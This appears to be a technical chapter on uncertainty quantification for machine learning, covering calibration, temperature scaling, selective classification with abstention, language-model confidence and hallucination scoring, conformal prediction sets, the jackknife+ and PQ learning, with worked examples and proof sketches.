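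Trying to detect errors instead of unfamiliar inputs doesn't remove the vagueness entirely. To measure how many errors a detector catches, a developer has to choose labelled inputs, including some unlike the training data. Familiarity also has some value as evidence, because a correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck, and the held-out score gives no reason to expect another correct answer on such an input.

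### Accuracy inside the accepted region

If a detector accepts only the foreign inputs that look familiar enough, the classifier might be as accurate on them as on the original data. Müller, Radev and colleagues tested this in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023), using nine classifiers and nine scores on 32 tasks. In each task, the classifier trained on several related kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and then had to classify a new kind, such as cartoons. They set the threshold to accept 95% of held-out images of the original kinds, and called the accepted inputs the *competence region*.

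Accuracy on the new images generally fell as the score rose, so the scores carried information about errors. The table compares the distance to nearby training examples in feature space with the largest softmax probability. "Gap" is the accuracy on accepted new images minus the accuracy on all the original images, in percentage points. "Coverage" is the share of new images accepted. All figures are medians.

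| Data set | Gap, feature distance | Coverage | Gap, softmax | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0 | 66% | −4 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | −13 | 82% | −12 | 84% |
| VLCS | −9 | 87% | −10 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita | −8 | 37% | −38 | 85% |
| DomainNet | −6 | 85% | −8 | 94% |
| SVIRO | 0 | 28% | 0 | 60% |

On four of the six data sets, accepted inputs had lower accuracy than the original data under both scores. The worst case is TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. The softmax score accepted 85% of the photographs from a new location, and accuracy on them was 38 points below the original. Feature distance rejected most of the photographs. Accuracy on those it accepted was 32 points higher than on all the photographs from the new location, but still 8 points below the original. The zero for PACS is a median of results that ranged from about 12 points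 below the original accuracy to 5 above.

Classifiers trained to handle new kinds of image were not consistently more accurate inside the region than an ordinary classifier. When Müller and colleagues added images from unknown classes, the choice of score mattered more, and scores based on features rejected more of the errors than scores based on logits.

They also tried to choose a threshold that would restore the original accuracy. Using held-out data of the original kinds, they estimated the probability of an error at each score, then accepted only inputs whose estimated probability of error was no higher than the original error rate. With a score that combines features and logits, the accepted inputs usually reached the original accuracy, but the method accepted few inputs. With the largest logit as the score, it accepted more, but accuracy often fell short, including on TerraIncognita.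 The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same probability of error on new images as on the original ones, and a developer can't check this without labelling some of the new images.

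## Calibrated confidence and the option to abstain

Detectors rank inputs by how strange they look, but their scores don't show how likely an answer is to be right. The simplest *confidence qualifier*, a statement about how far someone can rely on an individual output, is a probability that the output is right. If a model labels a scan as a tumour with 90% confidence, a doctor can weigh the 10% chance of an error against the cost of a second opinion. This works only if answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

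### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For a classifier $f$ that attaches a confidence $c(x)$ to each answer, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr_P\big(f(x) = y \,\big|\, c(x) = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

No finite test set can check this exactly, because few answers share precisely the same confidence. Testers therefore sort held-out answers into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

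$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

Like the held-out error, the ECE is an average over $P$, so it can hide a group for which the model does badly. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gives every answer 90% confidence. It is right on 855 of the 900 adults and 45 of the 100 children. In total it is right on 900 scans, so the ECE is zero, but its answers about children are right only 45% of the time. A tester could compute the ECE for children separately, but only after suspecting that age matters and collecting enough labelled scans of children.

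A calibrated model can also be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that always returning the overall class frequencies gives perfect calibration. If 2% of scans show a tumour, a model that gives every patient a 2% chance has an ECE of zero but finds no tumours. Researchers therefore also use *proper scoring rules*, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The constant forecast of 2% scores 0.0196, while a model that gives 90% to every tumour and 1% to every healthy scan scores 0.0003. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of methods for correcting probabilities, uses proper scores for this reason. It measures how much a method reduces the calibration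 error and how much it damages the original predictions.

### Temperature scaling

Large networks are often overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network with a 110-layer one on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. They think the training loss causes this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can reduce the loss only by making its probabilities more extreme. In one run, the late stage of training cut the test error from 29% to 27% but increased the logarithmic loss on the test images.

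The usual correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one number $T$ before computing the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.94 at $T = 1$ and 0.74 at $T = 2$. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second.

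The table shows some of Guo and colleagues' results. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, applies a full linear transformation to the logits.

| Data and network | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small older network | 4.9% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | did not converge |
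| Reuters news articles | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and the researchers fitted them on 5,000 held-out images, so it overfitted. A single temperature can hardly overfit, but it divides the logits by the same number for every input. In the example with the scans, it couldn't raise the confidence for adults and lower it for children if both had the same logits. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use.

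### Noise and lack of knowledge

A confidence of 50% can mean that the outcome is random, like a coin toss, or that the training data don't determine the answer. Statisticians call randomness in the outcome *aleatoric* uncertainty and lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. More training examples reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

In linear regression, the expected squared error at $x$ is $\sigma^2(1 + h(x))$, which separates into noise, $\sigma^2$, and a leverage term, $\sigma^2 h(x)$, that comes from not knowing the true line. An ordinary network's softmax has no term like $h(x)$, so its confidence can be as high far from the data as close to it.

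One remedy is a *deep ensemble*, in which the developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the probabilities. If every network gives 50%, the image is probably ambiguous. If half the networks give 99% and the other half 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement shows that the training data allow both answers. The networks usually agree near the training examples because they all fit the same labels. Nothing forces them to disagree elsewhere, so they can still all give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

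A *Gaussian process* makes uncertainty grow with distance by construction. The developer assumes that the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and chooses a covariance $k(x, x')$ that shrinks as two inputs get further apart. The variance due to lack of knowledge at a new input $x$ is then

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $K$ contains the covariances between training inputs and $k_x$ those between $x$ and the training inputs. With one noise-free training point and $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. It is 0 at the training point, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. Far from the data, the prediction returns to whatever the developer assumed before seeing any.

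The developer still has to choose how quickly the covariance shrinks. If the true function changes faster than that choice implies, the stated variance is too small even between training points. The exact calculation also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so for images people usually apply an approximate Gaussian process to a network's internal features. Two very different images can have similar features, and the variance will then be low for both.

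### Calibration under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on test images distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE when the distortions were slight, but its ECE rose considerably as they got stronger, and ensembles of ten networks did better. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't reproduce it, so the benefit didn't come from size alone.

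One test on 37 million advertising records replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. Temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Most methods also gave confident answers when a digit classifier received images that weren't digits. Ensembles were the best method overall, but their uncertainty estimates also got worse when the data shifted.

For images, Ovadia and colleagues measured calibration under shift only on artificially distorted copies of the test images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with more realistic changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner and wildlife photographs from new places. Ensembles of just three models were again better calibrated than single models. Models that started from a *foundation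 model*, a network already trained on a very large general dataset, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining the two approaches gave the best results.

Roschewitz and colleagues found an easy way to improve the calibration of single models under shift. They added photographs of textures to the held-out images used for fitting the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. This helped even with medical images, which look nothing like textures. The likely reason is that every confident answer about a texture is wrong, so the fitted temperature is higher. That would also explain why calibration on the original kind of image often got worse. For ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse under shift as well.

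They also tried adjusting the temperature for each input according to its distance from the training examples in the network's feature space. This helped substantially with mammograms, worsened some results on tissue images, and had little effect on several other data sets. The distance evidently carries some information about how much to trust an answer, but the relation differs between tasks.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that correcting newer networks' probabilities after training works well under mild shift but can leave a network worse calibrated than before under severe shift. This could happen if a network is underconfident on the original images. The correction would raise its confidence, which would then be too high on images where its accuracy has dropped. Even so, the newer networks had a lower ECE after correction than older ones under severe shift.

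*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests satellite-image models under simulated cloud. With heavy cloud, one model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 afterwards. The temperature was fitted on clear images, so it contained no information about clouds. Ensembles helped somewhat. A Gaussian process on the network's features roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. By contrast, Ovadia and colleagues found that a Gaussian-process layer did no better than two other methods, both of which did worse than an uncorrected network under shift. The benefit probably depends on the features, so a developer can't assume it will carry over.

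The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that developers need to calibrate models to the distribution they encounter after deployment. Fitting a single temperature requires few labelled examples, so this can be practical when the correct labels are available quickly. A self-driving car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can check the prediction a few seconds later and keep adjusting the temperature. A hospital that learns the correct diagnosis after three weeks will use an outdated temperature until then.

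### When to abstain

Once each answer has a probability, the system can decline to answer when the probability is too low. Suppose a wrong reading of a scan costs £1,000, and passing the scan to a radiologist costs £50. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of £1,000 × $(1-p)$. This is less than £50 when $p$ exceeds 95%. In general, if an error costs $E$ and abstaining costs $A$, the system should answer when

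$$p > 1 - \frac{A}{E}.$$

This is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow. It requires calibrated probabilities. If answers with a stated confidence of 96% are right only 85% of the time, the rule accepts them at an expected cost of £150 each, three times the price of a radiologist.

The penalties for wrong answers and abstentions are often hard to specify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a car that can either keep driving or hand control back to its driver. The paper uses two other quantities. *Coverage* is the share of inputs answered, and *selective risk* is the expected loss on those inputs (with the 0-or-1 loss, the error rate among answers). Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk too. The table shows ten hypothetical predictions in order of confidence. Each row gives the result of answering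 that prediction and all those above it.

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.84 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.77 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.69 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 0.52 | no | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. One confident mistake, at 0.93, raises the error rate from 0% to 25%. With thousands of predictions the curve is smoother, but confident mistakes still limit how low the error can go.

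The curve depends only on the order of the predictions. The average confidence in the table is 82% and the accuracy is 70%, so the model looks overconfident. Lowering every confidence by 12 points would leave the curve unchanged. With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the order, so it can't improve the curve.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A developer can set a maximum error rate and find the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and find the lowest error rate. A clinic whose radiologists have time for a fifth of the scans would set the minimum coverage at 80%.

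### A threshold with a guarantee

If a developer tries many thresholds on held-out data and keeps the one with the best result, the measured error rate will be too optimistic. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. The developer chooses a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, then takes $m$ labelled examples that played no part in training:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
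2. Count the answered examples $n$ and the errors $k$ among them.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$

4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

The left side of the equation is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. The search tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds, and dividing $\delta$ by that number makes the bounds hold for all the thresholds at once. With 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.001$, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% requires at least 943 answered examples, even if none is wrong.

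Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose error rate was 6.5% without abstention. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence, chose thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000.

| Target error rate | Error rate among answers on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

The thresholds worked well, but the published bounds seem too tight. For the 1% target, the network answered about 3,900 of the images used to choose the threshold and got about 31 wrong. Solving the equation with these numbers gives a bound of about 1.5%, while the paper reports 0.99%. Guaranteeing 1% at the stated confidence would therefore require a stricter threshold, which would lower coverage.

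The bound also assumes that the held-out examples and future inputs are i.i.d. If the distribution shifts, the error rate among answered inputs can be far higher than the bound. For example, Müller and colleagues' softmax threshold accepted most wildlife photographs from a new location, although accuracy on them was much lower. Even without shift, the bound applies only to the answered inputs as a whole. In the example where adults and children have the same 90% confidence, no confidence threshold can separate the two groups.

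### Confidence in language models

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. GPT-4's confidence was very well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterward. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an ECE of 0.7% before and 7.4% after, on a set of exam questions.

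*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the early figure was so low. Initial training minimises the same logarithmic loss that developers use to fit a temperature. If the model gave too much probability to a whole group of texts, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the excess. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective and can undo this.

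Token probabilities are harder to use for free text. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them, so a low probability may reflect many possible wordings rather than uncertainty about the answer.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This needs no access to token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions, Phan and colleagues asked models for a confidence with every answer. GPT-4o got about 3% right, and its calibration error was about 90 percentage points. They had kept only questions that leading models got wrong, so even a model that was perfectly calibrated on ordinary exams would look overconfident on this one. Someone who relies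 on a stated 90% usually doesn't know which kind of exam their question resembles.

A user can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so checking for agreement would have exposed the guesses. Agreement is a poor guide, however, when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so it gave at least one of these wrong answers five or more times.

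*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) estimates uncertainty in free-text answers by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how spread out the groups are. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, this measure had an average AUC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 without grouping by meaning and 0.70 when the model judged whether its own answer was true. The AUC measures only the ranking, so a developer would still have to convert the spread into a probability.

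It is less certain how well such confidence carries over to new tasks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. On new kinds of task, these predictions were partly useful but poorly calibrated. These results come from older models and would need to be tested on the systems of 2026 before being applied to them.

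### How scoring rewards guessing

A calibrated model can still give wrong answers. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, and if it has to name a date it will almost always be wrong. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate after initial training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that answer.

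Suppose two models know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 400. Model B guesses and gets 80 of them right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, B scores 68% and A scores 60%, even though B gives 320 wrong answers. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know".

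They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. This is Chow's rule with the threshold written into the question. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper's text says 2, but its formula gives 3). Model A still scores 60%, while model B scores 680 − 960 = −280 points, or −28%.

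The claim about expected scores is simple arithmetic, but the claim that this scoring causes models to guess is less certain. It depends on how strongly developers optimise for these benchmarks, and the paper doesn't test whether different scoring would change a model's behaviour. The proposal also requires models that can estimate whether their chance of being right exceeds $t$, which Kalai and colleagues say existing models may or may not be able to do. A tester can check this by asking the same questions with several values of $t$. At $t = 0.9$, for example, fewer than 10% of the answers should be wrong, and the model should still answer the questions it gets right more than 90% of the time.

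## Prediction sets and learners with guarantees

A stated confidence of 90% is only as reliable as the model that produces it. A *prediction set* is a confidence qualifier that lists several possible answers. A simple procedure can guarantee how often the set contains the right answer, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. For prediction sets, *coverage* means this frequency, not the share of inputs that a model answers.

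### Split conformal prediction

The most common procedure is *split conformal prediction*:

1. Fit the function to one part of the data.
2. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when $y$ looks like a poor answer for $x$. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability it gives to $y$. For a quantity, it can be the distance $|y - f(x)|$.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of $n$ held-out *calibration* examples.
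4. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.
5. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration examples and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.93 for the digit classifier. The prediction set then contains every digit with a probability of at least 7%. A sloppy image with 55% for 4 and 40% for 9 gets the set {4, 9}, and a clear 4 gets {4}.

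The proof of coverage requires the 999 calibration examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Examples that satisfy the i.i.d. assumption are always exchangeable. Since the function was fitted to other data, the 1,000 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is below the 900th smallest of the other 999 exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, so

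$$\Pr\big(\text{the set contains the correct answer}\big) = \frac{900}{1000} = 90\%.$$

Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof does not depend on the function's accuracy. A classifier that assigned scores at random would also reach 90%, but its sets would contain nine of the ten digits on average. A better function gives smaller sets. Difficult inputs usually get larger sets than easy ones, as the National Academies illustrate with 99% prediction sets for three photographs of fox squirrels.

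The 90% is also an average over calibration samples. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage for a given sample of 999 varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With very small samples, the procedure has to return every possible answer. For example, with eight calibration examples, $k$ is 9, so no threshold exists.

When outputs are complicated, the hardest part is choosing the score. The National Academies point out that most safety-critical applications predict things like the shape of a tumour or the path of a cyclist, and that each new problem seems to need its own way of representing uncertainty. A set of 400 possible paths can have 90% coverage and still be of little use in deciding whether a car should brake.

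### Intervals from cross-validation

Setting aside 999 examples is expensive for someone who has only 1,200. Cross-validation already produces a held-out error for every example, and it is tempting to use those errors instead. The *jackknife* does this with leave-one-out residuals,

$$R_i = \big|y_i - \hat f_{-i}(x_i)\big|,$$

where $\hat f_{-i}$ is the function fitted without example $i$. It takes a high quantile of these residuals and returns the interval $\hat f(x) \pm \text{quantile}$ around the prediction of the function fitted to all the data.

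This interval has no guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that $\hat f$ always trains on one more example than $\hat f_{-i}$, so their errors are not quite comparable. In an extreme, artificial case, a fitting procedure works well on an odd number of examples but returns the constant 1,000,000 on an even number. With 100 examples, every leave-one-out function trains on 99 and has small residuals. But $\hat f$ trains on all 100, so it returns 1,000,000 and its intervals never contain the true value.

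Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, fix this by using the leave-one-out functions for the new prediction as well. For a new input $x$, the *jackknife+* computes two numbers per training example, $\hat f_{-i}(x) - R_i$ and $\hat f_{-i}(x) + R_i$. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, the interval runs from the 10th smallest of the lower numbers to the 90th smallest of the upper ones. In the artificial case, all these functions are trained on an odd number of examples, so the interval is sensible.

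The guaranteed coverage is $1 - 2\alpha$, so an interval with a nominal 90% is certain to have only 80%. The proof treats the examples like players in a tournament:

1. Add the new example to the $n$ training examples. For each pair, fit a function to the other $n-1$ examples, and call the member of the pair with the larger error the worse one.
2. When the new example is paired with training example $i$, this function is $\hat f_{-i}$. If the new outcome falls outside the interval, the new example is therefore worse than at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of the others.
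3. Call any example with that property an outlier, and let $s$ be the number of outliers. Each outlier fails to be the worse one in at most $\alpha(n+1) - 1$ of its pairings. But the outliers have $s(s-1)/2$ pairings among themselves, and at least one member of each pair fails to be the worse one. So $s(s-1)/2 \leq s\,(\alpha(n+1) - 1)$, which gives $s < 2\alpha(n+1)$.
4. By exchangeability, the new example is as likely as any other to be an outlier, so the probability of a miss is below $2\alpha$.

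The theorem requires exchangeable examples and a fitting procedure whose output does not depend on their order. In practice the coverage is usually close to $1-\alpha$, according to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022).

The jackknife+ takes $n$ fits, but *CV+* with ten folds takes only ten, because it replaces $\hat f_{-i}$ with the function fitted without the whole fold containing example $i$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that CV+ avoids the worst case of ordinary cross-validation intervals for the same reason, since it compares each residual with the error of the same fold's function on the new input. The coverage guarantee for CV+ is also $1-2\alpha$, minus a term of at most $\sqrt{2/n}$.

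Stability raises the coverage guarantee from $1-2\alpha$ to nearly $1-\alpha$. In *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*, Amann, Leeb and Steinberger (2025) call a method stable if leaving out one example hardly changes its prediction for a new input, with a probability that tends to one as the data grow. If the prediction errors also don't grow without limit, even the ordinary jackknife, with its intervals widened by an arbitrarily small amount, has coverage of at least about $1-\alpha$ in large samples. This holds for the particular training data in hand, which matters because a user normally makes thousands of predictions with one fitted function. The result also allows the number of features to grow with the number of examples.

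When the learning algorithm is stable, the jackknife and the jackknife+ become equivalent in large samples. Amann and colleagues still prefer the "+" versions, which keep a guarantee even without stability. Their results for cross-validation require the number of folds to grow with the sample size, so they don't directly cover the usual ten folds.

### What 90% coverage leaves out

Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients are children, and the prediction sets never contain the correct diagnosis for a child. If the sets contain it for 91.8% of adults, overall coverage is 0.98 × 91.8% ≈ 90%, so the theorem holds even though its guarantee doesn't help anyone treating a child.

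Ideally, the coverage would be 90% at each individual input:

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \geq 90\% \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Without assumptions about the distribution, no useful procedure can guarantee this when the inputs vary continuously. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues with showing that any such guarantee forces trivial prediction sets. Lei and Wasserman proved a version for regression in 2014. The idea resembles the argument about functions that no test on the data can separate:

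1. Take an input $x$ and a region around it so small that it contains one input in a billion. The chance that any of 1,000 examples falls there is about one in a million.
2. Imagine a second distribution that differs from the first only inside this region, where the outcome is always some far-off value $y$.
3. Under the second distribution, the set at $x$ must contain $y$ with a probability of at least 90%.
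4. The data almost always look the same under both distributions, so the set must contain $y$ with a probability of nearly 90% under the first one too.
5. This holds for every $y$, however large, so the expected length of the interval is infinite.

A procedure can meet the requirement by ignoring the data, returning all real numbers nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study weaker requirements. One is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of inputs. A developer can meet this requirement with sets that cover 99.8% of all inputs, because even if the missed 0.2% all fall in one group that makes up 2% of inputs, they are only a tenth of that group. But such sets are often far too large, and Barber and colleagues show that no procedure can do substantially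 better without assumptions.

### Partial repairs

A developer who can list the important groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, and the proof then applies within each group. With 999 calibration examples, though, only about 20 are children. The children's threshold is the 19th smallest of 20 scores, and their coverage averages 90.5% but varies by about six points from one calibration sample to another. The developer must also be able to tell from the input who belongs to each group, which is easy for age but not for an undiagnosed disease.

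Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) extend this from groups to a chosen class of shifts in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*. The developer picks a family $\mathcal{G}$ of functions of the input. The method then lets the threshold vary with $x$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[g(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] \geq 0$$

for every non-negative $g$ in the family. If $g$ is 1 for children and 0 for adults, this is coverage for children. If $g$ is the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, it is coverage when the inputs come from $Q$ instead of $P$. A family containing a few functions of age therefore protects against many changes in the ages of patients at once. A larger family needs more data and tends to give larger sets. A family containing every function would require coverage at every input, which brings back the impossibility result.

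If the developer already knows the shift, they can use importance weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration score by $q(x)/p(x)$ and also reserve a weight for the new input, as if its score were infinite. In the example of the specialist clinic, patients in the rare region $A$ have a weight of 2,000 and others a weight of 0.8. Suppose none of the 999 calibration patients belongs to $A$. For a new patient in $A$, the reserved share is

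$$\frac{2000}{2000 + 999 \times 0.8} \approx 71\%.$$

This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every possible answer. The weighted held-out error for the same patients would have been only 0.8%. The method and the weighted error both require the relation between inputs and correct answers to stay the same, and the method's coverage, like the error, is an average over $Q$.

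The last repair adjusts the sets after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with a working miss rate $a_1$ and update it after every prediction:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $a_t$, which makes the next sets larger. If $a_t$ falls below zero, the method returns every answer and can't miss, so $a_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions shows that the actual miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and 10,000 predictions, this is about one percentage point.

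The proof makes no assumption about the data, so it covers even inputs chosen by an opponent. But it requires the correct answer to arrive after every prediction. It also limits only the average miss rate over time, so the misses could all fall on the same kind of patient or in the same week.

### Learners that may refuse

Prediction sets get larger when uncertainty is greater. A learner can instead abstain, as it does under the threshold rules. Those rules lose their guarantees when the inputs come from an unknown distribution $Q$, but a learner can regain a guarantee if it also receives unlabelled inputs from $Q$.

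Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this *PQ learning*. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it, and it must satisfy two requirements:

- On inputs from $Q$, it rarely answers and gets the answer wrong.
- On inputs from $P$, it rarely refuses.

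Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true function belongs to a known family:

1. Choose the function $h$ in the family with the fewest training errors.
2. Look for another function $c$ in the family that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the inputs from $Q$.
3. Refuse every input on which $h$ and $c$ disagree.
4. Repeat until no such $c$ disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from $Q$, counting only those that the learner still answers.

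The true function is one of the candidates for $c$, since it agrees with $h$ on all the training examples. When the search stops, $h$ therefore disagrees with the true function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the sample from $Q$. The algorithm never refuses a training input, so it refuses few new inputs from $P$. It stops after at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, because every round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the sample.

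The size of the errors depends on the family's *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_Q(\text{answers wrongly}) \leq 2\varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_P(\text{refuses}) \leq \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

A *halfspace* is a classifier that labels everything on one side of a flat boundary "yes" and everything on the other side "no". With ten features, halfspaces have a VC dimension of 11. With 95% confidence, a million examples of each kind guarantee at most 3.6% refusals on $P$ and at most 7.2% wrong answers on $Q$.

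The 7.2% is a share of all inputs from $Q$, including refused ones. If the learner refuses 90% of these inputs, up to 72% of its answers could be wrong. The theorem alone doesn't limit the refusal rate on $Q$, which can exceed the rate on $P$ by as much as the *total variation distance* between the distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set. If $P$ and $Q$ don't overlap, it is 1, and the learner may refuse every input from $Q$.

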